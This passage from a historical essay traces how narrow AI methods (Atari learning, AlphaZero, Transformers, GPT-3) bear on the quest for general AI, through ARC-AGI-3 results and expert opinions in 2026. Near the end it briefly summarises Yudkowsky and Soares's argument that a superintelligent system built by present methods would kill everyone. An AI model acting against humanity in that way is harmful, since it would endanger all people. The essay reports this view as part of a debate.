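Many people in mainstream AI were not troubled by the gap between such programs and human thought. The science writer Brian Hayes explained why in "The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence" (*American Scientist*, 2012), which compared early and recent programs for three tasks and found that shallow methods had usually beaten attempts to imitate people.

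Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s pursued subgoals and learned from its own wins and losses. Chinook, the later program from Schaeffer's team, searched at least 19 single moves ahead and looked up endings in a table of about 444 billion positions, without using subgoals or learning from its games. A 1970s translation program that tried to reproduce some of a human translator's mental steps never got beyond a prototype. The translation services people used in 2012 counted which French words tended to appear when a given English word was in the matching sentence, then put the most likely words in a likely order, mostly ignoring grammar and meaning.

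As an example of question answering, Hayes asked who beat the Boston Red Sox on 5 July 1960. A research system that extracted statements about who did what to whom found nothing, but Google's keyword search led him to the score. He was less sure about Watson, because even after reading its designers' explanation he could not tell how much of its success came from analysing meaning.

Hayes himself raised the objection that Samuel had wanted to find out how people learn, not just to win. He thought this objection was hard to defend, since brute-force methods had also proved useful in biology and optimisation. But he didn't consider the deeper questions settled. He wrote that shallow methods weren't supposed to work, and that explaining why they did might lead researchers back to the problems Minsky accused them of neglecting.

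Hayes's examples show that a machine need not imitate people to do a task well. Most of the AGI researchers had not denied this. Wang had said that a specialised solution, where one exists, beats a general one, and Hutter's AIXI is not based on psychology. They objected to the narrow range of such systems, but a shortcut that learns from data can be used more widely than one that stores answers. Chinook's table is useless outside checkers, while the statistical method can translate between any two languages for which there are enough matched texts.

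### One learning method for 49 Atari games

Shane Legg, who helped coin the term AGI, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and they said openly that they wanted to build general AI. In 2013 their team described a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. It beat earlier learning methods on six of them and a human expert on three. A 2015 paper in *Nature* extended the test to 49 games.

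The program received the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, along with changes in the score. Nobody told it what a ball or a ladder was. A neural network estimated, for each possible joystick action, how much reward would follow. After each action, the program compared its estimate with a better-informed one:

new target = reward just received + 0.99 × highest estimate for the next situation

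It then adjusted the network to move its estimate slightly towards the target. A reward could therefore raise the estimates for the actions that led up to it, although it counted for less the further away it was. A point 100 decisions ahead was worth 0.99^100, or about 0.37, of a point now. The program acted at random at first, and later mostly chose the action with the highest estimate. It also stored its recent experience and kept training on random samples of it, so that the network did not learn only from the last few seconds of play.

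DeepMind used the same algorithm, network design and settings for every game. The researchers had chosen the settings by trying them on five games, so the other 44 were a fair test of whether the method worked without further tuning. They compared the results with those of a professional games tester who had about two hours' practice on each game:

score = 100 × (program's points − random play) ÷ (tester's points − random play)

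The program scored above 75% on 29 of the 49 games.

| Game | Score | What the player has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 2,539% | React quickly, with frequent points |
| Breakout | 1,327% | Bounce a ball to knock out bricks |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13% | Plan a route around a maze while avoiding ghosts |
| Private Eye | 2% | Find clues and stolen objects across a large map |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0% | Reach a distant key before scoring anything |

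The program failed at Montezuma's Revenge because random actions almost never led to the first reward, a key, so it had nothing to learn from. If reaching the key took 50 decisions and a random choice was good enough half the time, random play would succeed about once in 10^15 attempts. A person who sees the key guesses that it is worth having. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger set, including Montezuma's Revenge.

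The method was general in a way that Deep Blue's was not, but each trained player was narrow. DeepMind trained a new network for every game on about 38 days' worth of play, more than 450 times as much as the tester's practice. A network that had learned Breakout was no better prepared for Pong than an untrained one. When researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle in Breakout slightly higher in 2017, a newer DeepMind learning method that had mastered the normal game did far worse.

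The AGI roadmap's video-game scenario called for one system that learns many games. DeepMind came close, using the same method for dozens of Atari games but training a separate player for each. The result still challenged the view that general ability needs many cooperating parts. Most participants at AGI-09 had favoured integrative designs, but DeepMind's method relied on one technique, a neural network trained by reward.

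### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The board game Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for it before DeepMind's AlphaGo learned one. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions. It then improved this network by having it play against versions of itself, and used the resulting games to train a second network to predict the winner from any position. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016.

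The next versions needed less human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero followed in December and used the same approach for chess and shogi as well as Go. *Science* published the full paper a year later.

AlphaZero has one network that looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result. The search then explores possible continuations, choosing at each step the move with the highest value of:

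Q + *c* × P × √N ÷ (1 + *n*)

- Q is the average result the search has found so far after this move.
- P is the probability the network gave the move.
- N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position, and *n* is the number of times it has tried this one.
- *c* sets how much weight to give to exploring.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. One move has had 60 of them, with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.4, so its score is about 0.57. Another has had only 10, with Q = 0.45 and P = 0.3, so its score is about 0.72. The search tries the second move next, although that move's results so far are slightly worse, because it has tried that move far fewer times.

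AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, running 800 of these simulations before each move. It then adjusted the network to favour the moves that the search had tried most and to predict the result of the game. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so the network could keep learning from it, and a better network then improved the search.

| Game | Opponent, a leading program | Result | Training time |
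|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | Won 155, drew 839, lost 6 | About 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games | About 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games | About 13 days |

The training times are short only because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. One chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games. Critics had complained that an unusual time limit put Stockfish at a disadvantage in the first chess match, in 2017, so the chess results here come from a later match under more normal conditions. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, which suggests that much of AlphaZero's strength came from how well its network evaluated positions.

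This complicates Hayes's history, because the brute-force approach had lost to a program that, like Samuel's sixty years earlier, learned by playing itself. But AlphaZero did not imitate human thinking either. Stockfish's developers then borrowed the idea for their specialized chess program, adding a small neural network in 2020 to evaluate positions.

### The shogi example ten years later

In 2007 Goertzel had used a chess program that couldn't play shogi as an example of narrowness. Taken literally, the example still held for AlphaZero, because DeepMind trained a separate player for each game. The chess network could not represent some shogi moves, since none of its 4,672 move outputs put a captured piece back on the board. The shogi network had 11,259 move outputs.

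Goertzel had also said that the programmer does the generalising. With AlphaZero, the programmer had far less generalising to do. People supplied the rules of each game and a way to represent its board and moves, and made a few small adjustments to the training. They did not have to supply any knowledge of how to play well, which had taken Deep Blue's engineers and their grandmaster years of work. The human effort needed for each new board game had fallen, which is a sign of slow growth toward general AI rather than a dead end.

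The facts fit both Kurzweil's account and Voss's. Kurzweil's side can point to a Go program that became a more general method in less than two years, while Voss's side can point out that the program's developers had wanted to build AGI from the start and had looked for methods that would work across many tasks.

The range of tasks was still small. AlphaZero taught itself to evaluate unfinished games, but like Deep Blue it relied on a list of legal moves, exact knowledge of what each move does and a direct opponent. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero also learned to predict the effects of its moves. But it still needed an enormous amount of practice, which isn't possible in work like medicine, where a doctor can't treat the same patient millions of times.

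In October 2017, Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite conclusions from AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky thought it supported his side of their earlier debate, since a fairly simple design had quickly surpassed human knowledge of Go without using other firms' tools or knowledge. Hanson replied that computer science had produced many simple, general tools that did superhuman work on particular kinds of problem, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. They had disagreed in 2008 about how many such tools a general system would need, and AlphaGo Zero's success at one board game could not settle that.

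## Language models and the return of the question, 2017 to 2026

In June 2017, four months before Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about AlphaGo Zero, researchers, most of them at Google, published a new neural network design called the Transformer. They built it for machine translation, the task from which Kurzweil had taken his best example of narrow AI. The language models that some people now call general AI are based on the Transformer.

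### From translation to predicting text

Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped this and relied entirely on attention, which lets every word collect information directly from the others. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, which describes what the word is looking for, a key, which other words' queries can match, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. The weight one word gives to another is:

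weight = softmax(query · key ÷ √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. In "John kept the telescope because it was cheap", suppose "it" scores 3 with "telescope", 1 with "John" and 0 with "cheap". Ignoring the other words, the weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so most of what the network now stores for "it" comes from "telescope". Training sets all the numbers, so nobody writes a rule about pronouns.

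Cassimatis complained in 2006 that separate modules pass on only their finished output. A Transformer has no separate modules for grammar and meaning, so one can affect the other at every layer.

Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight processors. It beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by more than two points on BLEU, a score based on how closely a translation matches human ones. They also got good results on analysing English grammar, an early sign that the design had other uses. The design was also fast to train because the hardware could process all the words of a sentence at once, which made training on far more text affordable.

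The part of the network that writes the translation, the decoder, produces one word after another and can't look ahead. OpenAI used the decoder alone and trained it on ordinary text to predict the next word. The penalty for each prediction is:

loss = −log₂(probability given to the word that actually came next)

Giving the right answer a probability of one half results in a loss of 1 bit, and giving it one eighth results in a loss of 3 bits. The text supplies the right answers, so people don't have to label anything.

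Predicting text draws on a wider range of skills than playing chess, even if it sounds just as narrow. A large body of text contains examples of nearly everything people do in writing. A network that can add will better predict what follows "17 + 25 =", and one that has learned some French will better predict the text of a French phrasebook. To keep its loss low, the network has to acquire many different skills, though only as far as they help with prediction.

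### What GPT-3 could do with a few examples

OpenAI used GPT-3 to test how far this would go. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That was more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) reports that the text came from books, Wikipedia and other web pages, a wider mixture than either earlier GPT model used.

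In the few-shot condition, the researchers put worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, into the prompt, followed by a new case. They did not update the model's parameters. For translation, the prompt could list pairs of French and English sentences and end with an untranslated French sentence. GPT-3 sometimes matched or beat systems trained specially for a task, for instance when translating French and German into English. It was much worse at translating English into either language.

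GPT-3 got two-digit additions right every time, but only about 80% of three-digit ones and fewer than 10% of five-digit ones. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance. It also kept nothing from one prompt to the next.

Still, GPT-3 could do tasks its builders had not trained it for, with its code and parameters unchanged. Deep Blue could not do this, and AlphaZero needed a new network for each game. GPT-3 was the first famous system in which the program itself clearly generalised, at least on text tasks.

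Companies later trained such models further, first on people's ratings of their answers and then on problems with answers that a computer can check. The second kind of training produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, holds that these models can automate work in any field where they have enough background knowledge and an exact check on correctness. The foundation argues that people's ability to reason, by contrast, is not tied to how much they know about a field. It cites the models' limited ability to cope with new fields as a key reason they still fall short of AGI.

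### How the older positions fit

Much of this history fits Kurzweil's view. A team working on a narrow commercial task found a method that spread to other tasks, much as he had predicted. But he expected programmers to combine many methods with the help of brain science. GPT-3 instead used one method on a much larger scale, and brain scans contributed little to it.

The AGI founders can point out that OpenAI set out to build general AI when it started in 2015, so someone had to aim for generality before the translation method became general. Voss had also advised solving the problem of learning once instead of engineering each skill. Yet he thought language could wait until a system learned as well as an animal or a young child. Language models reversed that order, writing fluent essays while robots still struggled with kitchen tasks.

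Goertzel's theory of cognitive synergy fares worst, because it predicts poor results until a system is nearly complete. The GPT models improved step by step, each was useful for something, and for several years most of the gain came from making one design larger. A defender could reply that these systems are not minds and will stall, or that later additions like long reasoning and external memory are the missing components. Both are possible, but the theory did not lead people to expect either.

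A single model replaced many of the separate programs that researchers had built for translation, summarising and answering questions. Brachman's plan of connecting parts from separate specialties doesn't describe this change either.

Participants in the 2000s debate largely overlooked the variety of the training data as a source of general ability. They argued over whether to assemble general ability from parts or design it into an architecture. The Transformer of 2017 was a dead end in Goertzel's sense, since a network trained on German sentence pairs learned only to translate. OpenAI reused the design and the training method for its language models, much as researchers had reused alpha-beta search in checkers and chess, but this time the new program was far more general than the old one.

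### Chollet's case against measuring skill

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, doubted that progress on task after task meant progress in intelligence. Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task shows little about intelligence unless we know how the system got the skill, because developers can produce skill by supplying prior knowledge or experience. IBM's engineers programmed knowledge of chess into Deep Blue, while DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from millions of games. With unlimited data, even a large table of stored answers would perform well.

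He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and ways of training, his measure is roughly:

intelligence ≈ average, over tasks the system masters, of generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test differs from the system's training. Priors are the system's existing knowledge of the task, and experience is the information it receives while learning. If two systems master the same task, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1 for both, the one that needs 0.2 units of experience scores 2 and the one that needs 1.1 units scores 0.5, even though both would do equally well on the final test.

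Legg and Hutter's formula has no such denominator, so a gigantic table of answers could score very highly on it but would score badly on Chollet's measure. Chollet's measure also makes precise Goertzel's complaint that the programmer does the generalising, because it counts anything the programmer puts in as a prior.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, calls skill-acquisition efficiency a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers the whole "sprawling intuitive notion". That doubt seems right, since a physicist who learned slowly and then had a brilliant idea would do poorly by this standard. The objection matters less to the dispute over narrow AI, because the two sides disagreed specifically about the ability to learn new tasks.

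Nobody can compute Chollet's formula for a real system, so he built a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles require only knowledge that people acquire very early, for example that objects persist and can touch each other. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones should not help.

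Narrow programs made some progress anyway. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 913 teams entered the first competition in 2020, and that the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, which was roughly Deep Blue's approach. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on the puzzle it is solving. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, notes that such training on single puzzles can outperform pretrained models.

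Language models then acquired skill through another kind of training. A company can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly referred to colours by name although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model must have been trained on data containing ARC's number-to-colour code, but the test doesn't show how much this familiarity with the format contributed to its score.

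### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers deliberately made these unlike the public ones.

The score compares the number of actions an AI takes on a level with a human baseline:

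level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI gets 25% of the credit for a level if it takes twice as many actions as the baseline. Extra credit for beating the baseline is capped at a small amount. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. The testers stop an AI that uses five times the typical human number of actions. An AI that completed only the first level, just before the cutoff, would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or about 0.27%, for the game.

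The best models scored below 1% at first. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led at release with 0.50%, while the launch announcement by ARC Prize (2026) gave 0.26% for frontier AI. The announcement put humans at 100%, which means that at least some people can finish each game, although a typical person would not finish them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level.

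The foundation had also hired researchers to write harnesses, programs that wrap around a model and manage how it plays. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness builders had seen a few public games and put useful strategies into their code. This is what Voss and Jovanović call the narrow AI trap, in which pressure to beat a benchmark leads developers to supply the intelligence themselves.

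In July 2026, OpenAI described a less specific kind of help in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The company argued that the official setup had understated the abilities of its model GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding the model's reasoning after each move. When the setup kept that reasoning and condensed long histories, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

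On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for both kinds of setup. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes a model writes. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warned against the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the gain from Sol to Astra was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

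Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics attribute the record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. The foundation's description of the adapter doesn't support this. The adapter manages memory and, unlike the Duke harness, contains no strategies for the games. A person taking the test also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The adapter does show how much a model's score depends on the software around it. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

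ARC Prize concluded that Astra had passed human level by the test's own measure. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledged that this had not happened. It called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

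Another reason for caution is that ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken during the game, while Chollet's formula divides by all of a system's priors and experience. The count leaves out thinking time and everything the model learned beforehand. The Standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. Outsiders can't rule out that Astra had trained on many similar games, a risk the foundation had warned about in April. The private games reduce this worry because a developer could not copy them.

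### Specialised and general systems at the mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, allows a rough comparison between specialised and general systems. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points.

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28, one short of gold | People translated the problems into a formal language; some solutions took up to three days |
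| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35, gold | Problems in ordinary English, contest time limits, official graders |
| 2025 | Experimental reasoning model (OpenAI) | 35, gold | Problems in ordinary English, contest time limits, graders chosen by OpenAI |

AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and learned from its successes using a method derived from AlphaZero's. In 2025 DeepMind replaced both with a version of its general model. Voss had written that Deep Blue would not have become champion if IBM had also designed it to do other work. The olympiad results suggest that this disadvantage of generality can disappear.

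The comparison is imperfect because the problems were different and language models had improved in the year between. DeepMind had also specially prepared its general model with extra training on mathematical problems and some hints on how to approach olympiad questions. Specialised systems had kept up too. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six 2025 problems with computer-checked proofs. The specialised systems of 2024 were already partly general, since DeepMind had used a version of Gemini to translate about a million practice problems into Lean for AlphaProof.

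### AlphaFold and the levels of AGI

AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, shows how much a narrow system can achieve. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years. The 2020 version trained on about 170,000 known structures and often came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

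The AGI-09 survey had used Nobel-quality science as a milestone for general AI, but AlphaFold can't read a paper or choose a research question. People chose the problem, designed the network and understood why the answer would matter. The network relies heavily on attention, an idea that had first succeeded in translation. It proved useful in biology too, again because researchers applied it there.

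*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2023, offers a way to place such systems. It rates performance and generality separately. These were its placements at the time:

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Gemini |
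| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Watson, Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the top 1% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

The table separates how well a system performs from how broad its abilities are, so a system can reach the top of the narrow column without qualifying as general. AlphaProof would rank high in the narrow column. Deep Think belongs in the general column, but its gold medal is weak evidence of its level there, because a general system has to reach a level across most mental tasks, including learning new skills. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are also weak evidence of its general level. Unlike the medal, they bear on learning new skills, but the test covers only one kind of game.

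Morris and colleagues described what a benchmark for determining a system's level should contain, but left the benchmark itself for later work, as the AGI roadmap had done in 2012.

### AI's share in AI research

If language models can do AI research, narrow work has also affected general AI indirectly, as Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought it might. Much of the evidence comes from the laboratories themselves. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and an automatic test selects the best. By the company's account, AlphaEvolve made one component of Gemini's own training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. This was self-improvement, but the gain was small because the rest of the training had not changed, and the two figures imply that the component took up only about a twentieth of the time.

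Independent measurements of programmers, whose work overlaps with AI research, are less favorable and quickly go out of date. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers who worked on 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026, METR reported early results from a second trial. Developers from the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, but the margin of error included no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, a refusal that may be better evidence of change than the figures themselves.

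Neither kind of figure measures the share of AI research that machines do. Speed on existing tasks is different from choosing what to study, and in April 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* still described the latest reasoning models as "bottlenecked by human intelligence". After Astra's results, ARC Prize was exploring how its next tests could evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, neither of which ARC-AGI-3 tries to test.

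### What the participants think now

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to about the time of the launch, and perhaps to Astra itself. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Both men have a commercial interest in the claim.

Wang would call these personal opinions. In the February 2026 version of his overview, he writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure AGI, and that claims that a system has some ability often rest on a single example. He objects to equating AGI with language models, which he thinks makes sense only if AGI means solving every problem that humans can solve. With NARS, he aims instead for a system that can try any problem it can represent. Yet he includes ChatGPT in his list of representative AGI projects and leaves out Watson and AlphaGo.

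Voss has been blunter. In 2023 he and Jovanović thought it "extremely unlikely" that language models would grow into AGI with minor enhancements. Their main reason was that the models learn nearly everything in advance and can't keep learning from experience as people do. Training a network on new material can also make it forget old material. They did expect language models to help teach a real AGI general knowledge, which is close to Wang's old view that a general core could use narrow programs as tools.

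Goertzel took a similar position that year in a paper on generative AI and AGI. He argued that improving language models bit by bit was not a practical route to human-level AI, but that they could form significant parts of a larger design. He has kept working on such a design, a successor to OpenCog called Hyperon. Legg is among the optimists. In late 2025 he still gave even odds of what he calls minimal AGI by 2028, close to a date he had published more than a decade earlier. Legg, Goertzel and Voss, who coined the term AGI together, now disagree about whether language models lead to it.

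Hanson, in a 2023 post called "AI Risk, Again", still thought it very unlikely that one system would suddenly improve itself past all others. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that companies grow modern AI systems through training without understanding them, and that a superintelligent one built by anything like present methods would kill everybody. Their argument doesn't depend on language models being the final step.

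Astra impressed the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models. The model had kept track of the ARC games in a compact notation of its own, recording objects, rules and plans. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this vindication of his long-held argument that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He may be right, but the notation appeared in notes that Astra wrote for itself, and Marcus complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the system worked. If training alone produced the notation, the result supports his view of what intelligence needs but weakens the case for building symbolic models in by hand.

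Marcus called his verdict very tentative. He did not think success on ARC proved AGI, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. In late 2024 he had bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks that AI might master. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, he estimated on 6 September that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria.

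Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that text alone can't teach a machine how the physical world works. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. This comparison assumes that a byte of video is as useful for learning as a byte of text, which is doubtful, since most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that trains models on data other than text.

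Chollet raised a different worry on a podcast in 2024. He said OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years, because language models drew money and attention away from other approaches. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, October 2026) revisited the remark, which Chollet made before reasoning models appeared and two years before Astra beat the human baseline on his foundation's games. His claim would be hard to test, because nobody can see what the neglected approaches would have produced with the same money.
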